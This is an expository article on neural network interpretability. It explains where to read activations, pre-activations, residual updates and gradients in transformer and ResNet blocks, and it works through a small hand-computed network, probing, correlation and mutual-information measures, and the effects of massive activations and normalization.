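# Which signal to follow when tracing information flow through a neural network: activations, pre-activations, residual updates or gradients

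## Where signals can be read in a network block

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the weights, which are the constants in those steps, but nobody decides what the intermediate numbers represent. Interpretability researchers try to work that out after training. They often trace which components helped produce the output for a given input, and what route the information took through the network.

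Tracing information flow often produces a circuit. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation whose nodes are components and whose edges represent information flow between them. Before drawing an edge, an analyst has to choose which quantity to count as the flow. At every step, the options include the values that enter a component, the values it computes inside, the amount it adds to a running total, the total itself, and the rate at which the output would change if any of these changed. Different choices can point to different components in the same network on the same input, so it helps to know exactly where each quantity is read.

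### Units, blocks and skip connections

The smallest component is a unit, or neuron. It multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. This gives z = w·h + b, where w is the weights, h the values from the previous layer and b the bias. The result z is usually called the pre-activation, as in *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers. The unit then passes z through a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line, to produce its activation.

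ReLU, the simplest common nonlinearity, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU and SiLU are smooth variants. Without nonlinearities, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, however deep the stack. But ReLU also loses information, because it turns both −0.1 and −50 into 0, and the original value can't be recovered from that unit's output alone.

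Designers group units into blocks, such as an attention layer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a layer of units followed by a layer that recombines their values), or a pair of convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every place in an image. Most modern blocks have a skip connection, which carries the block's input x around the block unchanged. The network then adds x to the block's result f(x) and passes on the sum, x + f(x).

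In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) built the residual network, or ResNet, on this pattern to fix a training problem. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their plain 34-layer network had a higher error than their plain 18-layer one, 28.54% against 27.94%. Its training error was also higher, so overfitting was not the cause. Adding skip connections, with no extra parameters, reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's error barely changed, at 27.88%. With a skip connection, a block can learn a correction to its input instead of having to reproduce everything worth keeping. He and colleagues found that these corrections were generally small, so most of a block's output may be its original input.

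The skip connection works best when nothing interferes with it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, took a 110-layer ResNet with an error of 6.61% on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 and halved the signal on every skip connection. The error rose above 20%. Halving the block's own result as well gave 12.35%. If the skip connection stays clean and no operation follows the addition, the state after n blocks is a plain running sum:

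xₙ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ₋₁)

A language model processes text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and this running sum at one token position is called the residual stream. Barez and colleagues take this description from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every block takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so each contribution is a separate term in the final state.

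### Normalization

Normalization rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, which helps keep training stable. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, then multiplies by learned weights and adds learned biases (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Llama 2 and some other models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Before applying its learned weights, RMSNorm turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into about (0.85, 1.13). ResNets use batch normalization, which computes the mean and standard deviation from a batch of examples during training and uses fixed values for both afterwards.

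When tracing information flow, the position of the normalization matters more than its formula. Early transformers normalized at the output of each block. In this post-norm design, the stream is no longer a simple running sum, because each normalization rescales everything that earlier blocks contributed. Modern models normalize before each block instead, as Ferrando and colleagues note, and only on the branch that leads into it, so the skip connection bypasses the operation. This design is called pre-norm. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives how training signals reach the blocks below an intervention on the stream, and two of its propositions hold for pre-norm networks but not for post-norm ones.

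Even a pre-norm network normalizes the stream before it reaches a block's units, so a contribution of fixed size has less effect when the rest of the state is large. The survey and the primer both handle this by holding σ constant for a given input. Normalization then becomes a linear operation plus a constant, most of which an analyst can fold into the neighbouring weights. This describes a single run well enough, but an experiment that changes the state usually changes σ too, so the original value no longer applies.

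### Inside a pre-norm transformer layer

One layer of a pre-norm transformer contains two blocks in a row. With LN for normalization, it computes

x′ = x + Attention(LN(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(LN(x′))

The attention block moves information between token positions. For the current position, each of its several heads computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then takes a weighted sum of linearly transformed copies of their normalized states. The block therefore has an input from each of these positions, and an analyst tracing what it took in has to specify which position. Its nonlinearity is the softmax, which turns raw scores into weights that add up to one. The scores before the softmax correspond roughly to z in a ReLU unit.

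The MLP block treats each position separately. The first matrix computes each hidden unit's z, the nonlinearity turns z into h, and the second matrix holds a fixed vector for each unit. Ferrando and colleagues leave out biases, as many recent models do, and write the block's update to the stream as a sum over units of h times the unit's vector. Gated designs such as SwiGLU, which Llama 3 uses, multiply the nonlinearity's output by another weighted sum before applying the last matrix, so an analyst has to state which intermediate value counts as the hidden activation.

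### Inside a ResNet BasicBlock

The smaller ResNets, such as ResNet18, are built from BasicBlocks. Göring and colleagues list the steps of a BasicBlock in order: a convolution, batch normalization, ReLU, a second convolution, a second batch normalization, the addition of the skip connection, and a final ReLU.

The block's final ReLU acts on the sum of the skip connection and the block's result, so subtracting the block's input from its output does not always recover what the block added. Suppose that in one channel the input x is 2 and the block adds f(x) = −5. The sum is −3, so the ReLU outputs 0, and the difference between output and input is −2 instead of −5. In their 2016 paper, He and colleagues observed that training pushed the sums above zero more often, so the final ReLU did little harm in a 164-layer network, but it cut values off more frequently in a network with 1,000 layers.

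Some BasicBlocks also shrink the image and double the number of channels. The input x then no longer matches the shape of the block's result, so the skip connection passes it through its own convolution and normalization, called a downsample module. The addition therefore uses a transformed copy of x.

In *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2024) recorded three values for each channel of a BasicBlock: the skip connection's input to the addition, the output of the second batch normalization, and the block's output after the final ReLU. For each channel, Longon optimized one image to maximize the skip value and another to maximize the batch normalization value, then divided the final output's response to the first image by its response to the second. A high ratio means that the incoming feature passes through to the output, and a low ratio means that the block's own feature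 overwrites it. Channels fell all along this range, but overwriting dominated in every downsample block and in the network's last block, which has no downsample module. The final outputs alone would not have distinguished these cases. The ratio is based on artificial images and a single network, and Longon's attempt to find out how the overwriting works gave mixed results.

### The reading points

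The two designs line up as follows.

| Reading point | MLP block of a pre-norm transformer | ResNet BasicBlock |
|---|---|---|
| Block input, x | residual stream, before normalization | output of the previous block |
| Pre-activation, z | a unit's weighted sum from the first matrix | a unit's value after the first convolution and batch normalization |
| Hidden activation, h | z after GELU or a similar function | z after the first ReLU |
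| Residual update, f(x) | result of the second matrix | result of the second batch normalization |
| Sum | x + f(x), the new residual stream | skip connection plus f(x), before the final ReLU |
| Block output | the same as the sum | the sum after the final ReLU |

Small design choices can change where a signal should be read. In the ResNets they trained themselves, Göring and colleagues scaled the residual branch by one over the square root of the number of blocks. The residual update is the value after this scaling, so a reading taken directly from the second batch normalization would be too large.

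Names for these places vary. *Shaping & Monitoring* uses "block outputs" for what the table calls residual updates, which the network adds to the stream. *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, a documentation page for TransformerLens, a library that reads and changes internal values, uses "block" for a whole transformer layer, including both attention and MLP. The library therefore has three names for the stream in each layer: `hook_resid_pre` on entry, `hook_resid_mid` after attention and `hook_resid_post` on exit. The values at `hook_resid_mid` are both the output of the attention block and the input of the MLP block.

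### Three senses of "pre-activation"

"Pre-activation" is the most confusing of these terms. It normally means z, the single number each unit has just before the nonlinearity. Göring and colleagues use the term slightly more loosely when they call the sum in a BasicBlock the pre-activation of the final ReLU. This is reasonable because the sum is the input to a nonlinearity, but it is better kept separate from z and has its own row in the table.

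People also use "pre-activation" loosely for the whole array of numbers that enters a block. That confuses x, the block's input, with z, which is computed from x by normalizing it and applying the first set of weights. Tool names make the two easy to confuse. The source code of an interpretability library on docs.rs, a site for Rust software, uses "pre" for both x, the residual stream before a layer (`hook_resid_pre`), and z, the MLP's pre-activation (`mlp.hook_pre`).

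The "pre-activation residual unit" of He and colleagues is a block design, not a value. "Pre" means that the activation function comes before the weights. In the original ResNet, ReLU came after the addition. The 2016 design moves batch normalization and ReLU in front of each weight layer, so nothing follows the addition and each block's output is exactly its input plus its update. This lowered CIFAR-10 error slightly in a 110-layer network, from 6.61% to 6.37%, and much more in a 1,001-layer one, from 7.61% to 4.92%. A pre-norm transformer keeps its skip connections free of other operations in much the same way.

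From here on, "pre-activation" means z and nothing else. The array that enters a block is the block input.

### Four questions inside "information flow"

The phrase "information flow" is as broad as "pre-activation". Kaiming He and colleagues describe information as propagating along skip connections in both directions, meaning values in the forward direction and gradients in the backward direction. A gradient is the rate at which a chosen output changes when an internal value changes slightly. An analyst tracing flow may want to know what is present at some point in the network, what a component receives, what it adds, or what the output depends on.

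Information is present at a given place in the network if an observer could recover it from the values there. Researchers often test for this by probing, which means training a small classifier to predict some property of the input from those values. If the classifier can tell whether a sentence is in the past tense, the values contain the tense in some readable form, though the network may not use it.

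A block receives the input x, while a single unit within it receives the pre-activation z, which already reflects that unit's weights. Two units with the same block input can therefore have very different pre-activations. Ferrando and colleagues describe the weights leading into each MLP unit as a pattern detector, and on that reading z measures how well the current state fits the pattern.

A block adds its own contribution, f(x), to the state it inherits. *InTraVisTo* (2025), a visualization tool for transformers, uses "information flow" in roughly the sense of such contributions. Its algorithm works down from the top of the network, dividing the flow into each state among the components below, including the skip connection, according to their relative contributions to that state. In one example, an MLP block at the 29th layer receives 1.7% of the flow, against at least 1.8% for the other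 contributions at that layer. These percentages describe the makeup of a state, and a block could have a large share without changing the final answer.

The gradient measures how strongly the output depends on a value, for very small changes in that value. The ordinary derivative of one component's activation with respect to another's combines direct influence with influence that passes through components in between. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) isolates the direct part by stopping the gradient at every component other than the source. The method also has to account for direct effects that skip many layers, since anything added to the residual stream remains available to later layers.

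The four signals can give different results. A block may receive a strong signal but add nothing because its pre-activations stay below zero. It may also add a large update in a direction that no later step uses.

To test an answer, experimenters change a signal and run the rest of the network again. Ablation replaces a component's signal with zero, an average or another fixed value. Patching replaces an internal signal with the value it had in a run on a different input. The terms vary here too. Example code in the documentation of Tuned Lens, another interpretability library, does both and calls patching "swap ablation".

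### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has a residual stream of only two numbers, (p, q), and three blocks, yet different signals rank its blocks differently. The stream starts at (4, 1). The output y is whatever value q has at the end. Each block contains one ReLU unit, with a rule for computing z and a fixed vector that the block adds to the stream for every unit of h:

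- Block A has z = p − 3 and adds (0, 2) per unit of h.
- Block B has z = q − 5 and adds (0, 3) per unit of h.
- Block C has z = p + q and adds (1, 0) per unit of h.

There is no normalization and no attention, and nothing follows the addition, so the sum and the block output are the same thing.

The stream first reaches block A, whose unit computes z = 4 − 3 = 1. ReLU leaves the 1 unchanged, and the block adds (0, 2), which brings the state to (4, 3). Block B receives this state, but its unit switches on only when q exceeds 5. Since q is 3, z is negative, h is 0 and the block adds nothing. Block C therefore receives the same state as block B.

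| Block | Block input | Pre-activation z | Hidden activation h | Residual update | Block output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 | (0, 2) | (4, 3) |
| B | (4, 3) | 3 − 5 = −2 | 0 | (0, 0) | (4, 3) |
| C | (4, 3) | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 | (7, 0) | (11, 3) |

The starting state and the three updates add up to the final state, (4, 1) + (0, 2) + (0, 0) + (7, 0) = (11, 3), and the output is y = 3.

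## Block outputs: what is present in the network's state

The simplest way to trace information flow is to look at each block's output and ask what someone could learn from it. In the small network above, the three block outputs are (4, 3), (4, 3) and (11, 3).

Block outputs are worth examining because they are the only input later blocks receive. Block C computes its result from the (4, 3) it receives, regardless of how those numbers were produced. The same is true of a pre-norm transformer, as long as "the state" means the residual streams at every token position, since attention can bring in values from earlier positions. If a fact is missing from the whole state at some depth, no later block can use it. Experiments that replace a whole state rely on this.

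An analyst can also record block outputs before deciding what to look for in them, whereas computing a gradient requires first choosing an output, such as the score of a particular word.

### Persistence through skip connections

The size of a layer's output is a rough measure of how much is going on there, but it doesn't show which blocks affect the network's output. In the small network, only block A changes the output y, from 1 to 3. The L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values, is 5 at the start, 7 after block A, 7 after block B and 14 after block C. Block B adds nothing, so its 7 comes entirely through the skip connection. Block C doubles the norm, but it writes only to p, and y depends only on q. Ranking the blocks by output size would therefore put C first and B level with A.

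A more refined measurement of the same states wouldn't help, because the states after A and B are identical. A sudden rise between two depths suggests that something arrived there, but we can infer very little from a long plateau about the blocks along it.

Large language models have plateaus like this. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) followed the largest values in the residual stream through several Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 attention and MLP blocks, the 14th block writes extreme values into a few dimensions at a few token positions. Blocks 70 and 72 cancel them by writing similarly large values of opposite sign. Across the models, the blocks in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to those dimensions. In Qwen3 8B, the largest values in the state therefore come mainly from block 14 for more than fifty blocks afterward.

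*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of the skip connections by removing them. Extreme values still appeared in early layers but largely stopped carrying over to later ones.

### Probing

Researchers fit a probe to the outputs at one depth, using many inputs whose relevant property they already know, and then test it on held-out inputs.

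*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this for the year of historical artworks and the longitude and latitude of places. Its probes received the average activation over each text. The scores below are R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Model | Year, linear probe | Year, MLP probe | Place, linear probe | Place, MLP probe |
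|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

All three models therefore contain some information about time and place. The MLP probe outperforms the linear probe in every case, although both are given the same values, so how much information an analyst finds depends partly on the probe.

For example, suppose an analyst wants to recover the small network's starting value of q from the state after block A, for many inputs. Block A adds 2·ReLU(p − 3) to q and leaves p unchanged, so the starting value is the new q minus 2·ReLU(p − 3). For the state (4, 3), this gives 3 − 2 = 1. A probe with a ReLU unit can learn this rule. A linear probe can't compute it exactly when some inputs have p above 3 and others below, even though the state fully determines the starting value.

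A more powerful probe has the opposite problem, because it may compute the answer itself. The starting state (4, 1) already determines y, so a flexible enough probe could predict the answer 3 before any block had run. Its success would not show that the network had computed the answer. A linear probe's success is therefore often more informative than an MLP's, because it shows that a later block could extract the property with a single weighted sum.

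Neither kind of probe shows that a later block does so, as *The Generalization Ridge* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) also notes.

### Correlations between units

Probing requires the analyst to name a property in advance. Another approach, borrowed from brain imaging, looks for units whose values rise and fall together. Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2024), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, run N inputs through a trained network and record the output of every hidden unit, giving each unit j a list of values a₁ⱼ, …, aₙⱼ. They then compute the Pearson correlation between every pair of units:

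ρⱼₖ = Σᵢ (aᵢⱼ − āⱼ)(aᵢₖ − āₖ) / √[Σᵢ (aᵢⱼ − āⱼ)² · Σᵢ (aᵢₖ − āₖ)²]

Here āⱼ is unit j's average. The functional connectome is the matrix G with Gⱼₖ = |ρⱼₖ| for different units and 0 on the diagonal. Because of the absolute value, units that move in exactly opposite directions count as strongly connected. For convolutional layers, *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (He and Songdechakraiwut, 2025) first reduces each channel's map to one number, such as its mean, and then applies the same formula.

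Songdechakraiwut and Wu trained 80 small image classifiers on each of three datasets, 20 with each of three regularization methods and 20 with none. They grouped the connectomes without using the labels, by comparing how clusters and loops in each graph break up as the threshold for a connection rises. Purity, which is 1 when every group contains only one kind of network, was 0.78, 0.87 and 0.88 on the three datasets. Comparing the matrices entry by entry gave only 0.32, 0.34 and 0.51, probably because unit 5 in one network has no particular relation to unit 5 in another.

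In a second experiment, Songdechakraiwut and Wu built a separate connectome for each class of image. The best methods grouped these by class with a purity of 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 by chance, so the patterns of correlation clearly depend on the class. They conclude that the networks process each class through distinct mechanisms. This goes further than the result, because a correlation has no direction and doesn't require any connection between the two units.

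Two units can correlate because they read the same source. In the small network, the inputs (4, 1), (5, 1) and (6, 1) give hidden activations of 1, 2 and 3 in block A and 7, 10 and 19 in block C, a correlation of 0.96. Some of this reflects flow from A to C, since A writes to q and C reads q, but both units also read p. Deleting what A writes stops A from affecting anything, yet C's activations become 5, 6 and 7, and the correlation rises to exactly 1.

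Zheng and colleagues build similar graphs inside language models, but they correlate dimensions of a layer's hidden state across the tokens of a single text. They trained probes on these graphs to predict perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. MLP probes on the graphs reached an R² of 0.89 to 0.91 in three small models, while every activation probe stayed below 0.45. The graph probes also did better on time and place than the activation probes in the table above.

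They take this to mean that the graph contains much richer information than the activations. That can't be literally true, since they compute the graph from the activations. But the graph keeps information about how the dimensions vary together from token to token, which an average over the text loses. The graph is also far larger, with about 0.6 million pairs for the 768 dimensions in each layer of Pythia-160M. Size isn't the whole explanation, though, because R² stayed above 0.6 when they kept only 1% of the connections.

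### Mutual information

Correlation detects only linear relationships. Mutual information is more general and measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are independent, so it seems like the ideal measure of what is present in the network's state.

A neural network is normally deterministic, and its values are close to continuous. If different inputs always lead to different states, each state identifies its input exactly, so no information is lost. This is true of the small network. From the final state (11, 3), an analyst can undo block C by computing (11 − 3)/2 = 4 for p, infer that block B was off because q is below 5, and subtract the 2 that block A added to q. This recovers the starting state, (4, 1), and the same procedure works for any input.

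The mutual information between the input and the state is therefore the same after every block. With 1,000 equally likely inputs, it is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If p and q can take any real value, it is infinite. The mutual information between a label and the state is also the same after every block, because an ideal observer can infer as much about the label from a state that identifies the input as from the input itself. A nonlinearity that maps different inputs to the same value can lower the mutual information, but how hard the information is to read has no effect on it.

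Researchers therefore estimate something coarser, and the result depends on how they coarsen it. InfoRidge, the method that Chang and colleagues introduce, uses similarities between states. It takes the state at the last token for N inputs, scales each state to length one, and builds a matrix with entries exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/2), divided by N. The entropy H is −Σ λ ln λ, where the λ are the matrix's eigenvalues. Chang and colleagues do the same for Y, the embeddings of the correct next tokens, and multiply the two matrices entry by entry, with rescaling, to get a joint entropy. The estimate is

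I(Z; Y) = H(Z) + H(Y) − H(Z, Y).

The formula gives a useful measure of how widely the states are spread and how well that spread matches the labels, but it doesn't measure Shannon information. For two inputs with different correct tokens whose embeddings are at right angles, it gives 0.56 if the two states are also at right angles and 0.04 if they are only 10 degrees apart. The true mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69, in both cases, because each state is enough to identify its token.

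Chang and colleagues fine-tuned four language models and found that the estimate generally rose through the early layers, peaked in the later-middle layers and then fell. They call the peak the generalization ridge, and argue that the layers after it increasingly memorize the training data. Their most detailed results come from GPT-2 Small on the arithmetic task of continuing number sequences that wrap around at 13. Out-of-distribution sequences wrap around at other numbers. They measured accuracy at a layer by stopping the network there and reading off its answer.

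| Layer | Estimated I(Z; Y) | Accuracy in distribution | Accuracy out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.13 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0% | 40.7% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.33 | 100% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.15 | 100% | 41.4% |

The estimate halves at layer 12, but the model still gets every in-distribution answer right, so the information about those answers must still be present. Most of the drop in out-of-distribution accuracy happens one layer earlier, while the estimate stays flat. At least in this model, the fall in the estimate looks more like a change in how the states are arranged than a loss of information. Chang and colleagues got a curve of the same shape with two other similarity functions, though both also depend on how the states are arranged.

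They have better evidence for their account of the last layers, from an experiment that doesn't depend on an estimate of mutual information. They froze the trained weights, gave each layer an adjustable multiplier on its contribution, and tuned only the multipliers. Tuning on in-distribution data generally gave the final layer more weight than tuning on out-of-distribution data did, which suggests that the final layer's contribution is more specific to the training distribution.

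Different measures of presence can also disagree about the same states. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B before each attention and MLP block, at the last token of 1,000 text samples. They compared each dimension's value with its value before the next block. The correlation was already above 0.8 in early layers and kept rising, as expected when the skip connection carries most of the state forward. But the mutual information between the same pairs fell sharply in the early layers.

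For two variables with a joint normal distribution, mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), so it rises with the strength of the correlation. A correlation of 0.8 gives 0.51 nats, and 0.95 gives 1.16. Where the estimated mutual information does not rise with the correlation, the values must be far from normal, or the estimate must be responding to something else, such as their growing size. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model redistributes information into simpler, more linear features. Both measures describe how well a dimension's value carries over, and a block that does nothing carries it over perfectly.

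### Massive activations

The extreme values that Sun and colleagues tracked are called massive activations, but they are entries in the residual stream, not hidden activations in the sense used here. They distort almost every measure of presence that compares or sums whole states.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the unusually large activations in Qwen3-4B to the MLP block of a single early layer, where the first token's values jump by a factor of several hundred. After that layer, the first token's state points in nearly the same direction whatever the text is about, so the cosine similarity between the first-token states of any two inputs is close to 1.

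A single large dimension can make two different states look almost identical by cosine similarity. The states (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but it drops to 0 if the first entry is removed. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) split cosine similarity into a sum over dimensions and showed that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the similarity of any two tokens.

Variance is just as sensitive to very large values. In models with such values in their middle layers, one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance there, while in models without them it takes hundreds to account for as much. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a probing study of words and their inflections, reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but a maximum of only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports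 an enormous first-token state in the same Llama model. The two studies may differ simply because they recorded different tokens, since including or excluding the first token can decide the result.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure entropy by stacking the states of all the tokens in a text into a matrix and calculating how evenly its total squared size is spread over different directions. In many models this entropy drops in the middle layers, which looks as though the network is compressing its information. They prove that one token with a very large state is enough to cause the drop. If its squared length is 100 times that of all the other tokens combined, a single direction must account for at least 99% of the total. In Llama 3 8B, the entropy normally fell to 0.02 bits, but it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits when they removed what the first layer's MLP block wrote to the first token.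 They still regard the compression as a real stage of processing, but the low entropy doesn't show that the other tokens carry less information than before.

Massive activations can create correlations too. Suppose two dimensions are uncorrelated over 255 tokens, each with a standard deviation of 1, but both equal 100 at the first token. Their correlation over all 256 tokens is about 0.975. This may partly explain a result from Zheng and colleagues, who looked for hubs, the dimensions with the strongest connections overall, in two small Qwen2.5 models. Of the top 50, nearly 40 were hubs in every text they tried. Their formula includes the first token, so the graphs are worth recomputing without it.

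The network relies on its massive activations, so they can't simply be deleted as noise. When Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest activations to zero in a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.0%. Zeroing four random ones left it at 63.7%. Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect for hubs. Zeroing the top 1% in a middle layer cut scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 45–70% across five Qwen2.5 models, while zeroing random dimensions lowered them by less than 1%.

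Researchers disagree about whether a network needs massive activations. Sun and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalization during training, without making the model worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that they came back when the model had a separate, protected channel for its answer, and takes this as evidence that they have a function.

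Massive activations seem to act as constants in models that already have them. In earlier experiments that Fahradyan and colleagues review, zeroing these activations did serious damage, but replacing them with their average over many inputs made almost no difference. The later blocks depend on these values, even though the values carry almost no information about the particular input.

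## Block inputs and pre-activations: what a component receives

In the small network, blocks B and C receive the same block input, (4, 3), but block B adds nothing while block C's unit reaches 7. The block input therefore shows only what a block could use. In a network that applies no operation after the residual addition, a block's input is identical to the previous block's output, so probes and correlations give the same results on both, with the same limits.

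A unit's weights determine what information from the input reaches its pre-activation. Block B computes z = q − 5, so its weights on (p, q) are (0, 1), and when q is 3 its pre-activation is −2 whether p is 4 or 4,000. Block C weights p and q equally, so (4, 3) and (5, 2) give it the same pre-activation. A whole MLP block usually loses less information at this step. Its hidden layer is typically several times wider than the residual stream, so although each unit computes only one number, the pre-activations together normally determine the normalized input.

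### Dividing a pre-activation among its sources

The block input is a running sum, and z is a weighted sum of that input. Leaving normalization aside for now, z is therefore itself a sum with one term for each source:

z = w·x₀ + w·f₁ + w·f₂ + … + b

Each term is the unit's weights multiplied by what one earlier block added to the stream. The division is exact, and in the small network it looks like this:

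| Receiving unit | From the starting state | From A | From B | Bias | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | – | – | −3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | – | −5 | −2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Each entry from a source represents a link that an experimenter could cut by removing that source from one receiver's input. Block A supplies 2 of block C's total input of 7. It also raises the pre-activation of block B's unit by 2, but the unit stays inactive.

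The entry from A to B has two factors. The first is 2 and depends only on the weights. Block A adds (0, 2) per unit of h, and block B's weights are (0, 1), so each unit of h in A raises B's pre-activation by 2. The second factor is h itself, which is 1 here and would be 2 if p started at 5.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use this factorization to trace circuits in language models. A single MLP unit in these models often responds to several unrelated things, so they first train a transcoder, a wider substitute for an MLP block in which only a few units are active at a time. A transcoder unit's contribution to a later one is its activation, which depends on the text, times a fixed dot product between the vector it writes and the later unit's input weights.

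Dunefsky and colleagues can also replace the earlier unit's vector with a token's embedding, which gives that token's direct contribution without running the model. For one unit in GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They inferred that the unit responds to European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

Contributions that pass through attention need a further assumption, because the attention weights also depend on the state. Dunefsky and colleagues fix those weights at their values from the run, so the breakdown into contributions shows what a head moved between positions but not why it attended to those positions.

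The division of z also applies to h only if the unit is active, because a ReLU leaves z unchanged only in that case. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the same method to image models, using transcoders that keep only the k largest pre-activations and set the rest to zero. A unit with a positive z can still be off there because k other units had larger values, and a sum over its own sources would not show this.

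### Normalization and the scale

In a pre-norm transformer, the weights act on the normalized state. RMSNorm divides every term in the sum for the pre-activation z by the same number r, the root mean square of the whole block input. If the analyst uses the value of r measured in the run, the terms still add up exactly to z.

Leaving out the normalization can produce large errors. The open language model OLMo-3 normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that adding up the contributions of OLMo-3's attention heads without this step gave 3.05 times the correct total. The ratio was 0.9999 when the measured normalization scale was included.

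The measured scale r applies only to the run it came from, because it depends on all the sources together. Suppose block B reads q after RMSNorm. For the state (4, 3), r is 3.54 and the normalized q is 0.85, of which block A supplies 0.57. Without block A, the state would be (4, 1). The normalized q would then be 0.28 if r stayed at 3.54, but r falls to 2.92, so it is 0.34.

A source can affect a unit even when its term in the unit's division is 0. If a later unit read the normalized q after block C, the state would be (11, 3) and r would be 8.06, so the value would be 0.37. Block C writes nothing to q, so its term is 0, but it cuts the normalized value by more than half by raising r.

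Massive activations have the same effect on a larger scale. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives, for both LayerNorm and RMSNorm, that one unusually large dimension increases the divisor and so shrinks all the others.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tested how much this matters by setting four extreme dimensions to zero at the inputs of certain attention blocks, either recomputing r afterwards or keeping its old value. In a 340-million-parameter model, the mean score on four tasks fell from 28.9% to 4.5% with the new r and to 15.2% with the old one. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the score was lower with the old r (22.3%) than with the new one (28.9%). An analyst therefore can't correct for a frozen scale by assuming that it always understates or always overstates the damage.

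The choice matters less in some experiments. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied backup components in GPT-2 Small, which contribute more when an experimenter ablates the main ones. With the scale frozen, the known backups kept 81% of this increase, so rescaling was not its main cause.

Researchers have also removed the normalization itself, first from GPT-2 (*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, 2024) and then from GPT-2 XL (Baroni, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025), where cross-entropy loss rose by 0.03. In these models, the output scores can be divided exactly among components without freezing the scale. But attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching, did not become significantly more accurate, so most of its error probably comes from something other than normalization.

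### Closed and inhibited units

Block A accounts for the whole rise in y, and block B passes nothing on. Ranking the blocks by the size of their pre-activations would still put B first, because B's −2 is larger in magnitude than A's 1.

The −2 is still informative because it shows how far the unit is from becoming active. Starting p at 5 instead of 4 brings block B's pre-activation to 0 and the output to 5. At p = 6, the pre-activation is 2, block B adds 6 to q, and the output jumps to 13. Across these three inputs, the pre-activation rises steadily from −2 to 0 to 2, while the hidden activation goes from 0 to 0 to 2 and so doesn't show that the jump is approaching.

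In image classifiers, which side of the threshold a value falls on seems to matter more than how far it is from the threshold. Göring and colleagues flipped the sign of a random 20% of hidden values, and accuracy fell to about chance. When they kept the signs and replaced every magnitude with a random number, a ResNet-18 still classified 93–95% of images correctly. The same replacement lowered the accuracy of plain feedforward networks by about 32 to 36 percentage points with ReLU, GELU or SiLU, but by only about 2 with tanh.

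Flipping signs was a harsher intervention than randomizing magnitudes, as Göring and colleagues acknowledge. Flipped signs could cause further errors in later layers, but when the researchers randomized magnitudes, they restored the original signs at every layer. Flipping an active ReLU unit also gives it a negative output, which a ReLU can't normally produce. The experiment is good evidence that the signs contain nearly enough information for the ResNet to classify images, but it doesn't show how well the ResNet would classify them if errors in magnitude could change later signs.

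Dividing a negative pre-activation among its sources can show why a unit is closed, which the total alone doesn't. In block B, the starting state and block A both push the unit up, but its bias of −5 keeps it closed. Another unit might also have z = −2, with 3 from the starting state, −5 from an earlier block and no bias. Only this second unit is inhibited, and deleting the earlier block would open it. Deleting block A would instead lower the pre-activation of block B's unit to −4.

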